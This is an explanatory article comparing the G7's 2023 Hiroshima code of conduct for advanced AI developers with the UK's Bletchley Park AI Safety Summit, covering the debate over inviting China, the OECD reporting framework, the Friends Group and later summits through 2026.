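# The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and the UK's Bletchley summit: two approaches to international AI rules since 2023

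## What the G7 and the United Kingdom each set up in 2023

On 30 October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Two days later the United Kingdom opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The G7 members had written their code among themselves, while the 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed a joint declaration on the risks of AI. Neither text is legally binding. Both came within a year of ChatGPT's release, when governments were trying to work out how to respond to a technology that a handful of companies were building. Both led to longer processes that were still running in 2026.

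### The G7, the OECD and China

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its work. Six of them first met in 1975 at Rambouillet in France, after the 1973 oil crisis disrupted their economies, and Canada joined the next year. The group cannot make law. Its leaders meet once a year and its ministers more often. Each member in turn holds the presidency, which gives it much of the control over the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023.

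China has never belonged to the G7. The founders deliberately chose advanced industrial democracies, according to Business Today's *Why isn't China in the G7?* (2026), and China would not qualify now. Newsday reported in June 2026 that it ranks far behind the G7 countries on the usual indices of political, press and economic freedom. The group once relaxed this standard for Russia, which belonged from 1998 until its suspension in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Another obstacle to Chinese membership is that much of the G7's recent business has been about China, including an infrastructure programme that the group launched to counter Beijing's own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

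The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is larger and more technical. It has 38 member countries, mostly rich democracies, and a permanent staff that collects data and drafts standards. To join, a country must convince OECD committees that it is willing and able to apply the organisation's legal instruments. In 2004, an OECD working group proposed four criteria for new members, including "like-mindedness". China is not a member here either, but the OECD's *Members and partners* lists it with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa as one of five "Key Partners", non-members that take part in policy discussions and surveys.

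The OECD adopted principles for AI early, in 2019, and the G20, a wider group of large economies that includes China, drew on them for its own. When the G7 turned to AI in 2023, it therefore had a text to build on and the OECD's secretariat to do the drafting. It also had the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an initiative that brings governments together with academics and other experts.

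### From Hiroshima to Bletchley

The communiqué from the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May (G7, 2023) opens with Ukraine, nuclear disarmament and economic security, and covers AI in a short passage further down. There the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. This began the Hiroshima AI Process. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) reprints the instruction and its suggested topics, which were governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use. The topics did not include weapons or loss of control over AI, which would later concern the British.

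Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK summit during a visit to Washington on 7 June. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. The government promised to build on the talks at the G7, the OECD and GPAI. By 10 August the summit still had no confirmed date or guest list, according to *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a client note from the law firm Akin.

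On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the Bletchley summit, beginning with a shared understanding of the risks and a process for further international work. On 7 September the G7's digital ministers held a one-hour video conference, with the OECD and GPAI present, and adopted a statement (G7 2023). In it they promised guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They had an OECD survey of the risks of generative AI available to them, and they already listed ten draft principles, most of which reappear with little change among the code's 11 actions.

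On 26 October Sunak gave a speech in London on the dangers of AI and confirmed that he had invited China. On the same day in New York, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced an advisory body on AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a Russian academic and an Emirati minister among its members. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished principles and code and called on developers to commit to them. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that day.

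Biden's order was the only one of these measures that imposed legal obligations. It required developers of the largest models to give the US government the results of their red-teaming, tests in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. Lang (2023), in *AI governance on a global stage*, called this "perhaps the toothiest obligation" to come out of the week. Donald Trump repealed the order when he returned to office in 2025.

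The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The governments agreed the declaration on the first day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies on the second day on a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The countries present also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

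### The two tracks compared

| | G7: Hiroshima AI Process | United Kingdom: Bletchley summit |
|---|---|---|
| Host in 2023 | Japan, as G7 president | United Kingdom |
| Governments taking part | The seven members and the EU | 28 countries, including China and all seven G7 members, and the EU |
| Subject | "Advanced AI systems" | Frontier AI |
| Main product | A code of conduct with 11 actions | The Bletchley Declaration |
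| Addressee | Organisations that develop AI, above all companies | Chiefly the states themselves |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Follow-up | Policy framework (December 2023), Friends Group of supporting countries (May 2024), OECD reporting framework (February 2025) | Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva planned for June 2027; AI safety institutes; Bengio's scientific report |

Every government in the G7 column is also in the Bletchley column, so the two tracks were never rival blocs. What Bletchley added was 21 other countries, twelve of which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD: China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Ukraine, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. (Published counts vary between 27 and 29, partly because some writers treat the EU as a country. The official list has 28 and the EU, and New Zealand joined in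 October 2024.)

The difference between the G7's "advanced AI systems" and Bletchley's "frontier AI" is smaller and vaguer than the labels suggest. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* explains its term only by example, as including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on very broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) tries to define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrow systems that could do similar harm. It is not obvious whether "today" means November 2023, in which case a great many later models qualify, or moves with the best model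 on the market, in which case few systems ever do. Biden's order instead used a threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Lang doubted that such a measure would stay useful over time either. The three texts drew the boundary differently even though they came out in the same week and at least two governments, the American and the British, were involved in more than one of them.

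The two texts differ more in whom they address. The G7 governments used their code to tell developers what they should do "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They committed themselves to little beyond proposals for monitoring. At Bletchley, governments mostly set out what they themselves would do: build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop domestic policies and meet again in 2024. They also said that companies at the frontier have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but did not give those companies a list of actions comparable to the G7's.

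In December 2023, the G7 ministers combined the principles, the code, the OECD's survey and a set of joint projects into the *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. On 2 May 2024, Kishida Fumio, the Japanese prime minister, launched the Friends Group at an OECD meeting with the support of 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. The British effort continued through further summits and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Sunak had announced the first institute a week before Bletchley.

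### What Japan wanted

In 2023 Japan had to work with G7 partners that were taking different approaches to regulating AI. A few weeks after the Hiroshima summit, Hiroki Habuka described the split in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He wrote that the European Union and Canada planned comprehensive and binding law, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States used guidance for each sector. The members could agree that rules should be "risk-based", but they meant different things by it. The EU's AI Act sorted uses of AI into four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk. Under the US standards agency's voluntary framework, each system was assessed by how likely a harm was and how large.

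Japanese officials left this gap in place and looked for common principles, so that a company working in several countries would at least meet the same basic expectations in each. This approach is usually called interoperability. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 white paper on Japanese policy, explains that Japan prefers it because the country gains most from brokering agreement among others. Japan cannot set standards through market weight, as the United States can, or steer global standardisation, as the EU does. As the only Asian member of the G7, Japan could also hope to soften the impression that the rules were Western.

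A voluntary code also suited Japan for domestic reasons. Its government had relied for years on non-binding guidelines, which most Japanese businesses follow. The CSIS paper attributes this approach to a public less anxious than Western ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. This claim about national cultures is broad and hard to test, but it fits the agenda that the leaders set at Hiroshima, which included copyright and disinformation but not catastrophic risks. The final code was broader and included biological weapons and self-replicating models among the risks that developers should examine.

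### What the United Kingdom wanted

The British government focused its summit on catastrophic risks from AI. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction for participants, names two kinds: misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people meant to keep in line with their intentions. The government left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs to "existing international processes" and to each country's own policy.

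Britain also openly wanted to bring countries together on AI rules. Five days after announcing the summit, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said he hoped to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety rules as well as the source of the ideas behind them, and he compared the summit to COP, the annual UN climate conference. Britain had some grounds for this ambition. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The government had put £100 million into an expert taskforce on AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised it early or priority access to their models for safety research. In June officials also argued that leaving the EU let Britain act faster.

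The UK was not proposing regulation in the ordinary sense, whatever the June speech implied. In October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His aims for Bletchley were a first international statement on the nature of the risks and a global expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. He added that leading on safety would bring jobs and investment to Britain, so commercial interest was part of the plan from the beginning.

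### Two disputes

Akin's list of unsettled questions about the British summit in August 2023 included whether China would take part and how the agenda would fit with the work of allies and other organisations. Both issues were open before either initiative's text existed, and both have been disputed since.

The argument over China is about who should lead. Diplomats use "like-minded states" to mean governments that share democratic values and security interests, and in 2023 the term distinguished the G7 and its partners from China. One option is for those states to settle rules among themselves first and bring in others later. The other is to include China in the main forum from the start, because it is one of the few countries able to build the AI systems in question.

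The other dispute is over the number of forums. By the end of 2023 the G7, the OECD, the UN and the new summit series were all working on AI, as was the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation then negotiating an AI treaty. Critics of such overlap speak of fragmentation, in which several bodies cover the same subject without coordination, so that rules conflict, work is repeated, or companies and governments choose the least demanding forum. The hosts saw a division of labour. The G7 leaders wrote that they looked forward to Bletchley, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) welcomed the G7 code in return. The matter looked less settled at the UN, where Guterres, announcing the advisory body in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, asked it to consider how to link the initiatives already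 under way.

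## The G7 code of conduct and the argument for starting with like-minded states

The G7's code is eight pages long. It opens with a preamble that touches on the rule of law, human rights and democracy, and then sets out 11 actions, each with a few paragraphs of explanation. Besides companies, the G7 invites universities, civil society groups and public bodies to endorse it. The actions fall roughly into four groups:

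- **Risk and security (actions 1, 2, 5 and 6).** Developers should test their systems before and after release, watch for misuse, adopt and disclose risk management policies, and protect model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from thieves and insiders.
- **Openness (3, 4 and 7).** They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and help people recognise AI-generated content.
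- **Research and public benefit (8 and 9).** They should give priority to safety research and to systems that help with climate change, health and education.
- **Standards and data (10 and 11).** They should help to write international technical standards, and should protect personal data and intellectual property.

### What the code contains and leaves out

Action 1, on testing, is the longest. Developers should test in secure environments at several points, above all before release, and combine their own tests with independent external ones. They should also keep records that make the data, processes and decisions behind a system traceable. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other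 models. The list also includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy, so the code covers the catastrophic risks that Britain chose for Bletchley and most of the risks it left to others.

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, written clearly enough for users to interpret the system's output. The G7 suggests including details of the safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. But it introduced this list with "for example", so a developer could leave out an unfavourable red-teaming result and still say that it had followed the code.

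Under Action 7, on content authentication, developers should attach provenance data to content where technically feasible. This data records where the content came from and identifies the model or service, but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools, such as ones based on watermarks, that let anyone check whether their system produced a given item. A separate tool for each developer would be of limited use to someone trying to check a single suspicious picture. Action 10 partly addresses this by encouraging developers to work on interoperable standards for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content.

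Under the code, developers should not build or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not specify when a risk becomes substantial or who decides. Biden's order, by contrast, included a numerical threshold. The code also has no enforcement mechanism, only a promise of proposals for monitoring, and it has no signatories. The text includes phrases such as "organizations commit to devote attention" but names no organisation that made the commitment, so in October 2023 nobody could tell from the code which developers had accepted it. The companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 did so by name.

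### The case for a small group first

After Bletchley, a policymaker familiar with the various international talks told a CSIS researcher that they did not expect binding international rules any time soon. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the policymaker saw the G7 code as a way to establish basic principles and a common language for more ambitious proposals later, "starting with likeminded allies and working outward" to a broader group of countries. The policymaker is anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely governments shared this view.

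Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, defend a similar position in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. They argue that the G7 should lead because its members take part in all the main international initiatives and host the headquarters of most global companies that develop advanced AI. Unlike the United Nations or the Bletchley summit, the G7 is also a group of democracies, so it can build human rights and the rule of law into its norms alongside safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, add that the G7 countries already cooperate on security, so they could share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and design export controls together. Both are hard to imagine in a forum that includes China.

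The argument works only if governments with shared values can agree on a more specific text and the agreement then spreads to others. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler gives an example of such spread, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to develop standards against money laundering. Those standards were effective well beyond the founding countries because a country that ignored them risked being blacklisted in the financial markets. Wheeler concludes that AI standards need comparable enforcement, since voluntary ones are only suggestions. On that reading, the task force is a poor precedent for the code, which has no penalty for staying outside.

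Access to the best models might serve as one. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an international forum to set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who described it as a space for "the different democratic countries" and hoped the standards would help them keep access to frontier models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the leaders that cooperation on model access and the chip trade should exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which cites a CNBC source. These executives have an interest in the outcome, since a single set of rules across rich markets would suit their companies, as Wheeler observes, and excluding China would hold back their competitors.

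A further difficulty is that the United States is the only G7 member that controls access to frontier models. Days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes a consensus among the other members that dependence on the United States is a liability. If the rules spread through access to models, Canada and Germany are in much the same position as countries outside the G7.

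Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The comparison is awkward for a forum of democracies, because the G20, which includes China, created the board.

One Japanese critic, the former digital minister Taira Masaaki, argued in June 2026 that if only the West tightens its rules while others advance without constraint, the result will be imbalance rather than safety. According to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he wanted governance modelled on nuclear arms control, with China taking part, but still counted the Hiroshima AI Process among Japan's contributions. Bitter also raises the problem of legitimacy, since a framework that leaves out China altogether cannot easily claim to be universal.

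### Disagreement inside the G7

Shared values did not produce agreement on regulation, even among seven countries and the EU. The digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April 2023, three weeks before the Hiroshima summit. The Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* obtained drafts of the declaration and action plans, which included a policy of aiming for consistent AI rules across the G7 (Asia News Network, 2023). According to the newspaper's sources, Europe strongly resisted this policy, apparently because it feared that Japan and the United States would use the talks to weaken the strict rules the EU was preparing. The EU wanted to call intergovernmental talks on AI rules a "long-term goal". Japan steered the ministers towards the word "interoperability" instead. A proposed phrase on assessing AI models under common standards was also dropped.

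This account comes from one newspaper and reports European motives second-hand, but the published texts are consistent with it. Writing for CSIS a few weeks later, Habuka noted that the G7 statements "do not attempt to harmonize" the members' approaches, and that the ministers had expressly allowed for different visions of trustworthy AI. The G7 also did not explain how technical standards would relate to each country's law, so a company could meet an agreed standard and still face conflicting legal duties. The code itself allows each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way.

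The claim that shared values allow a more specific text is only partly right. The G7 produced a practical list for developers, which Bletchley did not, but the code is vague on thresholds and enforcement, where its members' laws differed. Shared values were also less necessary for agreeing on the language of rights than the argument suggests, because the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed, also covers human rights, transparency and privacy.

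The looser aim of interoperability has fared better. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the members' regulations with the code and found a high degree of compatibility, although they also recommended a common vocabulary, which the members evidently still lacked. In June 2026 a French organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, made a narrower comparison, matching the questions in the new version of the OECD's reporting framework against the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, have strong or partial alignment. A company that already complies with EU law can reuse much of its evidence to answer the OECD's questions, though only the EU requirements are binding.

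### Which developers have reported

The G7 responded to the missing signatories with a reporting framework. Ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 asked the OECD to develop tools to monitor the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer. According to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 finalised the questionnaire in December and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code.

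The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the process, lists 17 organisations, including seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school. By the end of the year there were 25 reports.

The OECD then revised the questionnaire, chiefly to attract smaller firms. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, lets model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only deploy AI each focus on the questions relevant to them. It adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Many answers now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count practices as well as read about them. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September.

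| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| Reports | 25 during 2025 | 31 from June to September 2026 |
| Leading developers | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in April 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had pledged to report by May 2026 |
| Major Chinese developers | None among the first 17 reporters | None among those that pledged |

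Thirty-one reports in four months is a faster rate than 25 in eleven months, but the OECD had also considerably widened the pool of possible reporters. When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report, and encouraged submissions by 1 September. At least 20 of them had not submitted a report by the end of September. The OECD will now consider reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

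Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not among those that pledged. They may still have reported, since an organisation can do so without pledging first, and Anthropic and Google had reported the year before. Meta and xAI were also missing from the April 2025 group. The absence of Chinese developers is less surprising, because China is not a member of the G7, which wrote the code. Still, the framework is open to any organisation, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears on either list. The voluntary approach has so far had no visible effect on the developers that the G7 has the fewest other ways to influence.

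### What the reports can show

The most detailed findings so far concern agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi (1 December 2026), reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Of those 26, 20 described specific practices for identifying agents' risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach and the other systems it connects to. One firm that looks beyond the model, a micro-enterprise, checks what each AI tool "could do without human action".

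The gap between 20 and eight is useful to know because an agent with access to a company's payment system poses different risks from the same model in a chat window. An assessment of the model alone would miss the difference. The G7 wanted the framework to bring out this kind of information, which competitors and regulators can learn from.

However, the organisations are describing themselves. A report can show that a company describes a test, but not that the company ran it well or acted on the result. The counts could also understate how common a practice is, because a firm that did not mention it may have written a short answer. Since reporting is voluntary, a developer with poor practices can easily avoid comparison by not reporting. The 31 are not a representative sample of the industry, and a change between 2025 and 2026 might reflect a change in who reported.

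The European Council on Foreign Relations policy paper *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) calls for common risk indicators, which would make companies' answers easier to compare, and peer review, which would let others question them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy went further in a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, urging governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. It welcomed the first reports but argued that voluntary commitments could not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

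### The Friends Group

The agreement has spread much further among governments. The Friends Group began with 49 members, and Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined before the end of 2024. Membership had reached 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 66 in March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Thirty-four of the 66 members took part in the second meeting, held in Tokyo. Indonesia, Malaysia, Laos, Cambodia and Peru were among those that sent ministers, and Brazil attended as an observer.

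This is the outward movement that the policymaker had described to CSIS, and it has gone well beyond the rich democracies. However, a government that joins the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group takes on no duty to change its law or make its companies report. *AI Diplomacy*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries and regions that "endorse the spirit of the process". The group's activities under the 2026 action plan are also "on a voluntary basis". They include workshops on the OECD's principles and the reporting framework, one set of which is led jointly by the OECD, Japan and Thailand.

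The workshops may still help officials in countries that are only starting to write AI policy. But the code is a list of instructions for developers of the most advanced systems, and few of the newer members have such developers. Kenya's support, for example, does not change what developers do in California, let alone in Hangzhou.

### The G7 summits of 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile, the G7 leaders were paying less attention to the process. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" and a plan to encourage adoption by smaller businesses. In an annex, they promised to draw on the Hiroshima AI Process "to foster trust". Shamir and Khullar found that the discussions mostly left out the governance of leading models, and connected this with a wider shift that year from safety towards innovation and competition. The ministers continued the technical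 work at their December meeting in Montréal, where they praised the reporting framework and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

In 2026 the French presidency brought executives of leading AI companies to the leaders' lunch in Évian. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the meeting ended without binding commitments and that the G7 had not yet produced any enforceable AI regulation. The OECD had launched version 2.0 less than three weeks before the summit, alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting. But the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

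The leaders, however, returned to an idea their ministers had dropped in 2023. Bitter reports that they agreed at Évian to share data and to work towards impartial evaluations and "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. They did not put in writing any plan to use the reporting framework for this.

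## The Bletchley summit and the dispute over inviting China

The British government had promised a global summit, so it had to decide whether to invite China, a question the G7 could leave aside when writing its code. The government did not announce its decision until September 2023.

### How Britain settled the guest list

The summit was first discussed as a meeting of "like-minded" governments only. Before it took place, a commentary in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, said London appeared to have backed away from this position and was now arguing that "AI knows no borders". According to *China's anticipated presence at UK AI summit defies opposition*, an online rewrite of an August Politico report, Japan wanted democracies to agree on their own view of AI governance before they invited Beijing. American and EU officials also had reservations about inviting China but left the choice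 to London. People in the industry expected a compromise in which China would join the policy discussions but not the high-profile diplomatic events.

This account is second-hand, and its main sources are anonymous. But China Daily gave a similar account from China's side, blaming Washington's objections for a plan for China to attend only "in some capacity".

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September. He said that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded "one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. The Guardian also reported in September that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit because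 of concerns about espionage.

Sunak's own party was divided over the invitation. On 26 October his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw it. In her letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she said that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at such a meeting. Sunak replied in his speech that day that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit would cover safety but not advances in AI, "which we would not want to share with anybody but our allies". His assurance addressed the worry about sharing sensitive technology, but not Truss's doubt that China would comply with an agreement.

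### The arguments for and against

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on the summit's aims before the government published them. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. The G7, the OECD and any meeting called by the United States would probably exclude China by default, while the UN, which includes it, might struggle to make progress.

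Participants also argued that rules without China would not fully protect anyone. A major AI power without responsible safety policies could threaten the security of every other state, and export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay its ability to build high-risk models. China was still forming its policy on advanced AI, and governments are more likely to adopt a framework they see as partly their own work, so inviting China to a later summit might achieve much less.

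One participant disagreed. The presence of Chinese officials could make other states and organisations less keen to attend, make disagreement more likely and stop people from discussing some subjects freely. Garfinkel and Heim thought side meetings would reduce these problems but not remove them.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who studies technology regulation, accepted that a global approach without China would have limited impact, but expected China's presence to rule out discussion of governments using AI for domestic surveillance (Bradford, 2023). That would be a considerable loss, because China was one of the leading countries in surveillance technology. *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, a post on the investor's blog Air Street Press, argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government because they had not yet agreed among themselves on many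 of the issues. This argument is close to the Japanese position.

Much of the disagreement was about whether rivals can cooperate on one danger while competing over everything else. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought they could. He told Henshall (2023), for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons without having good relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was doubtful. American diplomats had told him that China routinely put its wider contest with the United States ahead of common concerns such as climate change and space debris. Drexel also suggested that China might want strict international safety rules if its leaders concluded that export controls would keep it from catching up with American AI, since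 such rules would slow the United States down.

### China's own proposal

China stated its position before the summit. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to Secretary-General António Guterres.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk and for AI that "always remains under human control". It says every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system, and asks for a greater voice for developing countries. It supports discussions within the UN on a new institution to govern AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and "unilateral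 coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The day before Xi Jinping announced the initiative, the United States had tightened its restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China.

Chinese commentators objected that Bletchley itself was an exclusive group. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), Qin An, an expert at a Chinese police law society, said that the "like-minded" countries were following the United States in forming a "small circle" of core allies. China Daily had called it "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to attend only to await other countries' decisions. The Chinese side was complaining about partial attendance, the arrangement that made the invitation acceptable to Britain's allies.

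### The two days at Bletchley

On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening plenary with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Wu presented the new initiative, defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took the last remark to refer to the American chip controls. Later that day, China and the other governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

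On the first day, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain described the leaders' meeting on the second day as one for "a small group of like-minded senior representatives". Wu was absent from the handshakes and the group photograph, and journalists asked why China had been left out. But the next day his ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). The British government would not comment on individual countries. Wu was junior to the others present, so protocol may explain part of his low profile.

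China did not back the second day's plan for testing new models, and its ministry declined to say why. The plan would have been an odd fit for China because it covered national security risks, and in the UK government's text the participants spoke of working with other governments "with aligned interests". All ten companies listed were American or European.

Sunak told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China and others had said he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong", he said. He was right about the Declaration, which China signed, but the agreement with the most practical content was among governments that already worked closely together.

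### What 28 countries could accept

The governments, including China's, agreed in the Declaration that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that people do not fully understand what these models can do.

The countries were much more guarded about what to do. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear a total of five times in the Declaration, which is about three pages long. Countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and noted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. A government could keep every promise in the Declaration without changing its domestic rules. This also weakens Truss's objection, because the Declaration contained very little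 that China could break.

Bradford's prediction about the agenda came true, in that the Declaration leaves out surveillance by governments. It does not mention democracy either. But neither of the texts that governments signed at the next summit, in Seoul, mentions surveillance, and China signed neither, so it is hard to blame the omission at Bletchley on China alone. The word "democratic" is a better test of how the guest list affects a text. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", while the ministers' statement, which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed, left democracy out. Inviting a wide range of countries seems to remove that kind of language, whether or not China is among them.

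China also gained a role in the scientific work, since the UK government said that participating countries would have representatives on the advisory panel for Bengio's report. Carnegie Endowment (2023) saw the panel as a possible first step towards a permanent body for assessing advanced models. China's role on the panel may have been the most useful result of inviting it, because agreeing on the evidence requires less of rival governments than agreeing to shared tests of each other's models.

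### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Text agreed by governments | China | United States | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Agreed | Agreed | Main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: ten countries and the EU | Not at the leaders' session | Signed | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity |
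| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed | First and most detailed part |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories | Signed | Did not sign | Part of one theme among five |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration: more than 80 countries and organisations | Endorsed | Endorsed | One theme among seven |
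| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet held | – | – | Part of one of two priorities |

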